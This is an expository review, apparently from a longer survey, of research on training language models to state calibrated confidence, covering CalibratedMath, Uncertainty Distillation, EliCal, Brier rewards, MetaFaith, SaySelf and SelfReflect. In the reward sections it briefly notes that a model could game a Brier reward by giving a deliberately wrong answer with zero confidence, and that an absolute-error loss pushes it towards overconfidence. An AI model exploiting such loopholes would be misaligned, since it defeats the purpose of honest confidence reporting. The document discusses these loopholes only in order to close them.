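The overall distribution changed only a little, but the totals don't show how many individual questions moved. At least 446 questions (4.5%) must have changed band to produce these figures, and the true number could be much higher, because moves up and down cancel out in the totals. FAITH's labels are also more sensitive than a score to small changes. One correct answer where there was none turns "Unknown" into "Known", and one stray answer turns "Honest" into "not Honest". The argument from the penalty is even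 weaker for Liang and colleagues' method. Its preferences also come from the original model's answers, but they set the penalty for drift to zero.

An outdated label can still be useful. A question that was hard for the original model is probably harder than most for the trained model too, so the model can learn during training to treat the label as a sign of difficulty. The label does not have to be true of the current model for that purpose, but it does if it is meant to tell the model or a user how reliable the model is now.

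The direct remedy is to sample new answers periodically during training, recompute the labels and retrain the estimator. This takes more compute, though the answers are short. On Xue and colleagues' hardware, ten samples for each of 10,000 questions took 25 minutes with the 8-billion-parameter model. Another option is to do without stored labels, as in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, where the model in training judges its own latest responses. It splits each response into separate factual claims and checks them against external sources, and the results become rewards for individual tokens. The feedback therefore always concerns the current model, but it affects only the reward, and the prompt doesn't describe what the model knows.

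## How are models taught to state their confidence in words?

FAITH puts its descriptions in the prompt for the model to read. A model can also learn to write a self-assessment beside its answer, so the user sees, for example, "Canberra (high confidence)". To teach this, researchers usually estimate a number first, either how often the model is right or how much its sampled answers agree, and then attach a phrase to it.

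### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to state how confident it was in its answers. As far as they knew, it was the first model to do this in ordinary language with good calibration. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks including addition, rounding and finding remainders, and divided each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written. GPT-3 had difficulty with different questions than people do, so it could not become well calibrated by copying human expressions of doubt.

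Each training example consisted of a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence, which was the share of questions in the whole sub-task that GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, every example from that sub-task had the target "44%", whether its answer was right or wrong. Lin and colleagues concede that this produces some poor targets. For example, the answer to 10 × 10 might get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails at most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

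In another version, the model stated its confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage, and each word covered a range of 20 percentage points. The team first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then switched to the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom because they did very slightly better. The results for "words" therefore compare five arbitrary categories with percentages, and do not show whether a meaningful word helps.

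Researchers trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on two unfamiliar sets of questions. One set covered multiplication and division, and the other, called Multi-answer, had questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on Multi-answer, so to be well calibrated on Multi-answer, it had to state much higher confidence than it had learned to state in training.

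The table gives two errors for each method as percentages, and lower is better. The squared error compares the stated probability with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration error is similar to the ECE, but with the same number of answers in each bin.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
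|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Written names | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Written percentages did best by a wide margin on Multi-answer. On multiplication and division, the percentages were no better than stating the same confidence every time, and their calibration was the worst of the five. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated under the shift, which seems fair for Multi-answer but not for multiplication and division.

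The names did worse than percentages on Multi-answer and better on multiplication and division. When the team trained on multiplication and division instead, the names did better on both other sets, with squared errors of 16.4 against 17.0 on addition and subtraction, and 30.5 against 36.3 on Multi-answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two formats perform about equally well. Any advantage the names had may have come from the model having only five categories to learn. The model trained on percentages seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

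GPT-3 might have learned only which arithmetic questions look hard. To test this, the team fitted a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared errors were 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on multiplication and division, compared with 29.0 and 12.7 for GPT-3 using names. Surface features could therefore explain most of the result on Multi-answer, at least for the version with names. However, 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some usable information about its own reliability. Later studies test directly whether stated confidence comes from a model's internal state.

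### From sampled answers to phrases

Lin and colleagues' targets require questions already sorted by type. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) set a separate target for each answer, using samples from the model. In their main experiments, the model answered each of 20,000 questions 100 times. A program then grouped the answers by meaning and recorded each group's share of the samples. Their tests used multiple-choice questions, so the program only had to extract the chosen option and standardise punctuation and capital letters. For longer answers, another model would have to judge which ones mean the same thing.

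These shares usually overstate the probability of being right, so the next step corrects them. Isotonic regression uses the known answers to the 20,000 questions to fit a curve from the share of samples to the rate of correct answers. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. The corrected probability then goes into one of five equal ranges, each with its own phrase, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

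Suppose that 67 of 100 answers to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra and 33 mean Sydney. With invented figures for the correction, the training data would look like this:

| Answer | Share of samples | Corrected probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.67 | 0.55 | medium confidence |
| Sydney | 0.33 | 0.15 | very low confidence |

The last step is to fine-tune the model on its own answers with the phrases attached. Hager and colleagues always keep the correct answer if the model produced it, and in the main experiments they add at most one wrong answer per question. After training, the model writes an answer and a phrase in a single pass, without any sampling.

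They tested two small models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. The comparison methods included P(True), P(IK), token probabilities and clustering 20 samples by meaning.

| Model and test | AUROC | Best AUROC of another method | Accuracy | Accuracy with prompting alone | Accuracy when confidence is high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
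| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 63.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.669 | 53.2% | 61.3% | 75.9% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 68.5% | 83.3% |

Uncertainty Distillation had the best AUROC in all four cases. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other methods, because the researchers also sorted those methods' continuous scores into five categories, which discards some of the ranking. Without training, the confidence phrases had very little relation to accuracy. When Llama 3B was simply asked to state its confidence on SocialIQA, it was right 68.4% of the time in its lowest category and 65.1% in its highest.

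Accuracy fell in all four cases relative to prompting, by 8 points for Llama 3B on MMLU. Hager and colleagues do not consider the drops notable, but the losses might matter to users. Part of the cause is probably the wrong answers in the training data, which give the model the examples of low confidence it needs but also teach it mistakes. In a separate experiment with an older and smaller model, increasing the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

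The correction step matters a great deal for some models. Without it, the AUROC of Llama 3B on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. The correction curve never falls, so it can't put a lower share above a higher one. It probably helps by changing which of the five ranges the shares fall into. If most of the raw shares are above 0.8, nearly every answer gets "very high confidence" without the correction, which spreads the answers over more phrases.

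Like semantic entropy, the method can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The correction only makes each phrase right on average. If 90% of unanimous answers are correct, they all get "very high confidence", including the 10% that are wrong. The fine-tuned model might still learn to recognise some of these errors from the question, but its training targets don't reward this.

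The correction also needs questions that the model did not see in earlier training. On a model whose earlier training had included the calibration questions, token probabilities did better than Uncertainty Distillation, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.873. Developers often can't check whether a model has already seen the questions, because many models come without a list of their training data. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Hager and colleagues leave for future work whether the phrases stay accurate on new kinds of question.

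They describe the phrases as arbitrary and chosen for the reader's convenience. The model could have learned any five labels, as with Lin and colleagues' names. The meaning of "high confidence" helps the user, but the method doesn't require the model to use that meaning.

### How many correct answers does calibration need?

Collecting 20,000 questions with reliable answers is expensive in many fields. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) presents EliCal ("elicitation then calibration"), a method that needs far fewer. Before the model answers, an extra output layer gives its confidence as a number, which a developer could translate into phrases as Hager and colleagues do.

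Training has two stages. In the first, the model produces its most probable answer to each of about 560,000 questions, along with 20 sampled answers, and another model checks what share of the samples agree with the most probable answer. The extra layer learns to predict this share, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the second stage, the same layer trains on a small set of questions with known answers and learns to predict the share of samples that are correct. If the model always wrongly answers "Sydney" to a question, the target is 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second.

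The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged over five datasets that supplied training questions and five that did not.

| Method | Questions with known answers | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| First stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
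| Second stage only | 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| EliCal | 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

Using 1,000 known answers, EliCal reached about 98% of the best AUROC achievable with 560,000, according to the paper. Random scoring already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement over random scoring. EliCal achieved about 95% of that improvement, which is still impressive with less than 0.2% of the labels.

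The labels helped most where the samples agreed on wrong answers. On one dataset, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement among the samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached 0.821. Uncertainty Distillation's targets leave out errors where the samples agree.

The results on unseen datasets are limited evidence of generality, because all ten datasets ask for short free-form answers and most draw on Wikipedia. The paper therefore also tests on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. EliCal still outperformed training on correctness labels alone there, even when both used all 560,000 labels. Learning to predict agreement seems to carry over to a new format better than learning from correctness labels does.

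This method reduces the need for labels but not computation, since sampling 20 answers for each of 560,000 questions produces more than 11 million answers. But two samples per question worked just as well, with an average AUROC of 0.844 on the familiar datasets. A single target from two samples is very noisy, but the noise averages out over so many questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Fine-tuning requires a target confidence for every example. In reinforcement learning, the model instead states a confidence and gets a reward based on that confidence and whether its answer is correct. The reward should be highest on average when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct. A reward based on the *Brier score*, the squared error that Lin and colleagues used, has this property.

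Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states the probability *q*. The loss is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on what the model states. The other term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability minimizes the expected loss. If the model is right about Canberra with probability 0.67, its expected loss is about 0.22 when it states 0.67 and 0.33 when it states certainty.

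On Multi-answer, Lin and colleagues' constant baseline had a squared error of 34.1. The constant was 31.1 percentage points away from the actual accuracy, *p*, which contributes 0.311², or 9.7 points, to that error. The other 24.4 points are *p*(1 − *p*), which no constant could have removed.

Some plausible penalties do not have this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, its expected value would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). For any *p* above one half, this falls as *q* rises, so the best strategy is to claim certainty, and a model trained on this loss would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

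The same argument covers words. Suppose the model can choose only from a fixed set of phrases, and phrase *k* stands for the probability *v*ₖ. The expected loss for choosing it is

$$(v_k - p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the best phrase is the one whose value lies nearest *p*. If five phrases stand for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best one for Canberra is the phrase for 0.7. Using words costs little, because with these values the nearest phrase is never more than 0.1 away, which adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss.

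This assumes that everyone reads a phrase the same way. If readers take it to mean different probabilities, with mean *m* and variance *V*, the expected loss becomes (*m* − *p*)² + *V* + *p*(1 − *p*). Disagreement between readers therefore raises the expected loss even if the phrase's average meaning is right.

A Brier reward also creates a loophole if it applies to the answer as well as the confidence. The model could answer "Paris", state 0% confidence and have no loss at all, whereas an honest attempt at the question costs 0.22. Adding one point for a correct answer closes the loophole. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is then

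$$p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. It comes to 1.45 for Canberra and 1 for Paris.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing the answer in advance. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, receives a question and its own earlier answer. It reasons in writing about how uncertain the answer is, then gives a probability that the answer is wrong. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method similar to PPO that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depends only on the final probability, so a high reward doesn't show that the reasoning explains the model's doubt.

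They compare a Brier reward with one of their own. For theirs, they sample several answers to each training question and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. From the similarities between the vectors they compute an entropy, which is low if the answers have similar meanings and high if they are scattered. A fitted S-shaped curve turns this into *u*, an estimated probability of error, and the reward for stating *û* is

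$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |\hat{u} - u|)$$

Using plain distance as the loss causes no problem here because the target is a fixed probability rather than a right-or-wrong outcome. The loss never falls below 0.05, so the model gains nothing by getting closer to the target than that.

| Method | Trivia and search questions: ECE | Trivia and search questions: AUROC | School mathematics: ECE | School mathematics: AUROC |
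|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.99% | 0.519 | 32.22% | 0.538 |
| No training, with reasoning | 34.17% | 0.662 | 22.25% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.70% | 0.834 | 33.28% | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.15% | 0.667 |

The models were trained only on trivia and search questions. On these, models trained with the Brier reward ranked answers slightly better but had twice the calibration error. On mathematics, their calibration was worse than with no training.

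That doesn't contradict the derivation, which shows where the optimum lies but not whether training reaches it. Each training question has one fixed answer, which is either right or wrong, so a model can lower its Brier loss by memorising outcomes and becoming overconfident. Jenane and colleagues' smoother targets give it less to memorise. Entropy can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but correctness can, which may explain the Brier reward's small advantage in ranking.

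On mathematics, the two rewards had almost the same AUROC, so the large difference in ECE comes from the overall level of confidence. Jenane and colleagues tested one model and one unfamiliar dataset, so it is hard to rule out that this level matched the model's accuracy by chance.

### Longer answers

A phrase at the end of a page-long answer can't show which claims are well supported and which are guesses. Hager and colleagues trace linguistic calibration, the idea that a model's wording should show doubt when its answer is wrong, to 2022 work by Mielke and colleagues. Band and colleagues published a version in 2024 that judges text by how well it informs a reader. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies methods for measuring uncertainty, describes the key step as a reward from a surrogate reader, a second model that takes the place of a person. The surrogate uses the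 text to forecast the answers to related questions, and the writing model gets a higher reward when the forecasts are more accurate.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about Canberra, and the surrogate reader must then answer which year Australia's parliament moved there. If the paragraph gives 1927 without hedging, the reader puts nearly all its probability on that year. If the paragraph says "probably 1927", the reader might put 0.7 on 1927 and spread the rest over other years. The unhedged version scores higher if the date is right and much lower if it is wrong. Under a scoring rule like the Brier score, the wording that scores best over many such questions is the one that leads the reader to the actual probability that the answer is right. An evasive paragraph scores poorly because it gives the reader no information about the answer.

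This removes the need for a list of phrases with fixed confidence values. A hedge means whatever the reader takes it to mean, and it can apply to one claim without applying to the next. But because the reader is a model, training may adapt the hedges to how that model interprets them rather than how people do.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also focus on how readers perceive a text, but use rewriting instead of training. Three language models stand in for readers, and each rates an answer's apparent confidence three times. Yeh and colleagues keep the whole spread of ratings because one reader may take a hedge to mean a confidence of 0.6 and another 0.8. They built a dictionary of hedges the same way, by having the three models rate statements containing each hedge.

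To correct an answer, the method first estimates its confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 samples, and adjusts the estimate with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. It then finds the five hedges whose ratings are closest to the adjusted estimate, and another model works suitable ones into the answer. When that model had to choose hedges itself from the corrected numbers, its wording matched the numbers much less closely. Language models apparently need help putting a probability into words, even when they are given the number.

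Across three question-answering benchmarks and five models, the rewriting reduced calibration error by an average of up to 58% per benchmark when the correction came from the same kind of questions. It also helped when the correction came from a different benchmark, and agreement among samples was the most reliable signal in both cases. Yeh and colleagues also report improvements of up to 66% in what they call "faithfulness", which measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. This measure compares the wording with the truth, not with the model's own uncertainty as faithful calibration does.

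The questions in these benchmarks have fairly short answers, so the results show that rewriting can match hedges to probabilities, but not that it works for a page of text. The three raters are models, although the team checked their ratings against human ones.

### Making the wording faithful

*MetaFaith* tested the faithful calibration of 16 models on ten datasets, using the averaged faithfulness score, which is 0.5 for a model that never hedges. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and their answers often sounded almost completely certain even when their sampled answers conflicted.

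Short instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, and their exact wording made little difference. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best instruction for each dataset, picked after the results were known. Worked examples, step-by-step instructions and similar techniques added at most 0.08 on average.

Some methods for improving ordinary calibration made the wording much less faithful when the researchers combined them with a basic instruction to hedge. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with a prompt that makes the model list facts and reflect on them, and to 0.13 with a method that gives more weight to relevant tokens when estimating uncertainty. Adjusting the temperature had mixed effects but often helped. A developer who improves calibration therefore can't assume that the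 wording will also become more faithful.

The judge in these tests was a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rated how decisive each claim sounded. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the set-up in the earlier study that introduced the score. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still too low to read much into small differences between models' scores.

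MetaFaith's own method improves the prompt. One language model follows a master prompt to write calibration prompts that draw on *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The answering model then receives one of these prompts as a standing instruction to reflect on its confidence and express that confidence in its wording. This requires no training or access to the model's internals. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those produced without it in 83% of comparisons.

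Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on MetaFaith, report in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) that this kind of prompting lowers accuracy and depends on how well the model follows instructions. They turned to training instead.

Fine-tuning is the simpler way to teach models to state their confidence in words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample a model's answers, add hedges that reflect how much the answers vary, and train the model on the result. Because the examples come from the model itself, they match its knowledge at the start of training, which a general-purpose dataset of hedged answers can't do. The researchers also aim to leave the model's distribution of answers unchanged. If they succeed, the hedges don't go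 out of date the way FAITH's labels do. Liu and colleagues object that the method's fixed sentence patterns make the hedging repetitive and unnatural.

One method trains the model to write a confidence score after every sentence. It mainly rewards agreement between these scores and the model's intrinsic confidence, which is estimated by sampling. Smaller rewards for correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format are meant to ensure that the model improves this agreement without making these worse.

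The new element is that the model also judges its own performance. Call a sentence faithful if its score is close enough to the sampled confidence. For each response, let *F* be the share of faithful sentences, and let *F̂* be the model's own estimate of how well its scores match, which it gives in reply to a separate prompt. The accuracy of this judgement is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2$$

As usual in GRPO, the training reinforces responses that score above the average of their group. If a response has above-average faithfulness, Liu and colleagues multiply the part of the reinforcement that comes from faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that four of five sentences are faithful, so *F* is 0.8. If the model also estimates 0.8, *Z* is 1 and this part of the reinforcement doubles. If it estimates 0.3, *Z* is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. The bad estimate reduces this part by only an eighth, so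 a response with above-average faithfulness gets most of the boost even when its estimate is this far off.

Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and say the trained models also became better at judging their own performance. Training on one dataset improved faithfulness on ten tasks without reducing accuracy.

The trained model still writes numbers. A second language model replaces them with hedges, using a table that matches ranges of confidence to expressions, and revises the answer to read naturally. Liu and colleagues separate the two stages because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalise repetition. The separation also lets developers change the style for a different audience without retraining. Human judges preferred the resulting wording to that of the strongest alternative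 in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those ratings assess the second model's writing, and its hedges can still express more or less confidence than the original scores.

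## Can a model describe why it is unsure and what else it might have said?

Replacing "70%" with "probably" makes an answer read more naturally, but the word still only conveys how confident the model is. A longer description can also include the other answers the model might have given, or the reason it is unsure.

Suppose a model leans towards Canberra as the capital of Australia but sometimes answers Sydney. It could express this in three ways:

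- "Canberra (60%)."
- "It's probably Canberra."
- "It's most likely Canberra, but it could be Sydney. The capital is where the federal parliament sits, so that would settle it."

A reader can use the percentage to decide whether the answer is reliable enough for the purpose, and a program can compare it with a threshold. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, includes a prompt that tells the model to revise any answer with a confidence below 50%. The model could keep the answer "Canberra" at 60% but would have to revise it at 40%, and the percentage doesn't show what else to consider. "Probably" supports the same decisions less precisely, and a program would have to convert it into a number first.

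The third reply shows what to check. A reader who remembers that Parliament House is in Canberra can settle the question, and a model with a search tool can look up where the parliament sits. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that explanations of doubt could lead a model to use a tool or ask the user for clarification. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving the model its own summary when it reasons about a follow-up question. Neither team tested these uses.

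A model can name alternatives without writing full sentences. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses a prompt that requests up to four possible answers, including "None of the above", with confidence scores that add up to 1. For the capital of Australia, the result might be Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and none of the above 0.1. This format provides the alternatives and a number to compare with a threshold, but not the fact that would decide between them.

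Alternatives are also easier to verify than reasons. If a model names Sydney as an alternative, researchers can ask the question again many times and see whether it ever answers "Sydney". Repeated answers can't verify a reason, because they show that the model is inconsistent but not what causes its doubt.

### Training a model to explain its doubt

Xu and colleagues built their training data by comparing a model's responses to the same question. Mistral 7B answered each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, 100 times, writing out its reasoning every time. A program grouped similar responses and kept one from each group. If none of the kept responses was correct, the team dropped the question. Otherwise they used the correct response as the target answer and its group's share of the samples, rounded to a whole number out of ten, as the target confidence.

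GPT-4 then compared the remaining responses and explained in one to three first-person sentences why the model was uncertain. Its instructions include a worked example about the husband of an actress in the film *Sky High*. The correct response, which names the actress as Kelly Preston, had a 6% share, while Kristen Bell had 33% and Kelly Clarkson 17%. According to the explanation, the actress is probably Bell instead of Preston. It continues, "I am confused about her voice acting roles with on-screen appearances."

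In a case like this, the fine-tuned model learns to answer "Preston", explain that Bell is more likely, and state a confidence of 1 out of 10. This fairly describes the original model's samples, but a user would reasonably wonder why the fine-tuned model didn't answer "Bell". The mismatch arises because the program used the reference answer to pick the target answer, and the model won't have a reference answer for a new question.

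After fine-tuning, PPO adjusts the model with a reward based on the Brier score. If *I* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 2(I-c)^2$$

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would also get the maximum reward, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since PPO raised accuracy on three of the six test sets and lowered it on the other three. The reward also ignores the explanation, so this stage doesn't train the model to explain itself truthfully.

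The table compares the trained model with six other methods, including asking for a confidence score, measuring agreement among samples, and training on "sure" and "unsure" labels. The last column is for Mistral 7B trained on correct answers alone.

| Test set | ECE | Lowest ECE of another method | AUROC | Best AUROC of another method | Accuracy | Accuracy, trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
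| HotpotQA | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.716 | 0.664 | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.611 | 0.598 | 53.5% | 46.2% |
| StrategyQA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.607 | 0.550 | 59.6% | 38.1% |
| FEVER | 0.370 | 0.397 | 0.648 | 0.569 | 53.9% | 40.0% |
| HaluEval | 0.266 | 0.278 | 0.732 | 0.584 | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| ParaRel | 0.327 | 0.393 | 0.682 | 0.618 | 63.2% | 53.7% |

SaySelf had the best calibration error and AUROC on every test set, although several of the calibration margins are tiny. The calibration errors are also hard to interpret, because the formula that Xu and colleagues print averages the gap between confidence and outcome over individual answers, without sorting them into bins. By that formula, even perfectly calibrated answers with a confidence of 0.6 have an average error of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the figures can't be compared with those of other papers. With or without bins, a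 model that always gives full confidence has an error of 1 minus its accuracy, which on HaluEval would be 0.158, well below SaySelf's 0.266. The AUROCs are better evidence that the confidence scores are informative.

The explanations appear to make the confidence scores much more informative. When Xu and colleagues left them out of the training data, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.50 on all six test sets, which is no better than chance. The model writes its explanation before its confidence score, so it may choose a better number once it has named the alternatives. But the model trained on answers alone had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.61. It is strange that training on confidence scores without explanations made the scores less informative than not training on them at all, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Something other than the missing explanations may have gone wrong in the version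 trained without them.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, uses a prompt with the same order. The model answers, analyses where it could be wrong and which other approaches might lead to different answers, and then gives a confidence score.

### Does the summary match the model's answers?

Kirchhof and colleagues ask only whether a summary conveys the model's distribution over answers. An ideal summary would be as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large set of its past answers. If *A* stands for the sampled answers, *S* for the summary and *B* for a further answer, this means

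$$p(B \mid A) = p(B \mid S)$$

The SelfReflect score tests this with a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A second model, the judge, sees a newly sampled answer with one word removed. It predicts the missing word once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 other sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match.

In their example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the judge has to complete "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." The summary gives Barton a probability of 70% and names two alternatives.

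| Missing word | Probability after reading the summary | Probability after reading the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The summary makes Deakin too likely, so matching the predictions would require moving a tenth of the probability from Deakin to other words. SelfReflect uses a similar measure, the 1-Wasserstein distance, and averages it over the words of 50 new answers to each question, skipping very common words. Lower scores are better. A summary that omits Sydney, invents Melbourne or gets the relative likelihood of the answers wrong should score worse.

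To validate the score, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and worse summaries of sampled answers. SelfReflect scored the good summary higher than one with altered facts 99% of the time, and higher than one that was accurate but left out some possibilities and details 93% of the time. A language model that rated summaries with a prompt based on Xu and colleagues' rated the good summary higher than the altered one 98% of the time, but higher than the incomplete one only 47% of the time. In a study with human raters, SelfReflect agreed with the majority nearly as well as individual raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

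Pasting all 50 samples together would probably get an excellent score without being a useful summary, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend reporting length alongside the score. Like faithful calibration, the score also does not measure whether the model's answers are true.

### What models write with and without their samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of factual questions. Each model tried to summarise its possible answers, either directly or after reasoning about them. The baseline was the model's most probable answer, with no summary. The table gives scores for five of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

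| Model | Most probable answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |

Unaided summaries were usually worse than no summary. The only improvements were one or two points, mostly in small models. For four models trained for long reasoning, the summaries were also 1 to 12 points worse than the plain answers.

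The plain-answer baseline has an advantage when a model gives the same answer every time, because that answer is then the ideal summary. Qwen2.5 72B did this on half the questions. But this doesn't explain the whole result, because on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model did so only 18% of the time, and its unaided summaries still scored 99 and 100 against 95 for the plain answer.

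The summaries have the right form but often name the wrong alternatives. Asked when the town of Valdivia in Colombia was founded, Qwen2.5 72B summarised its view as 16 July 1679 or possibly 15 August 1679. Ten of its sampled answers gave dates from 1616 to 1886, but none gave either of those two. A summary can also express doubt when the sampled answers all agree. Ten samples all gave 1988 for the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, but the summary also listed 1986 as a possibility.

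This model's summaries invented doubt much more often than they hid it. On 36% of 1,500 sampled questions, the summary hedged even though the model's answers agreed, and on 7% it showed no doubt even though they disagreed. Across the three question sets, the summaries hedged on about two-thirds of the questions the model answered consistently and 85% of the rest, so hedging gave some information about consistency. But much of that difference may only reflect which set was harder, since within SimpleQA the summaries hedged about 90% of the time whether or not the answers agreed.

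These results can be reconciled with evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that six reasoning models were generally better calibrated than non-reasoning models. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, greatly improved the confidence scores of DeepSeek R1-32B by making it reason at length before answering, which they believe lets it explore its possible answers. If a model thinks of several plausible dates, it may correctly infer that the question is hard and lower its confidence, even if those dates aren't the ones it would have given.

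Models did much better when they could read their own samples. Summarising 20 sampled answers beat the baseline for 19 of the 20 models, and on one set of questions the summaries were as good as those people wrote from the same kind of samples. The method took about 4.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer. These results show that the models can summarise a set of answers, but not that they know what they would answer, since another model could presumably write the same summary from the same samples.

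Most of these summaries were short. One gave "Back to Basics" as the answer, with "classless society" as a less likely alternative. For about 5% of trivia questions, the samples varied so much that the summary became a long list. One listed eleven awards that might be the highest in the Boys' Brigade, a youth organisation. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that in such cases a rough description might serve the reader better, for example that the answer is some large British technology firm.

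Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of its own samples apparently led it to memorise summaries without learning to describe its uncertainty. After 20 passes through data from Natural Questions, a set of search queries, its score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On new questions from the same set it barely changed, from 94 to 93, and on trivia questions it worsened from 95 to 98. Training the model to prefer summaries to plain answers didn't help either.

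This casts doubt on SaySelf, in which Xu and colleagues also trained a model on summaries of its samples. They used nine times as many questions and added reinforcement learning, so their model might have learned something that Qwen3 8B did not. But they judged its explanations with a method that, in Kirchhof and colleagues' version, could not distinguish complete summaries from incomplete ones.

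### Reasons invented after the fact

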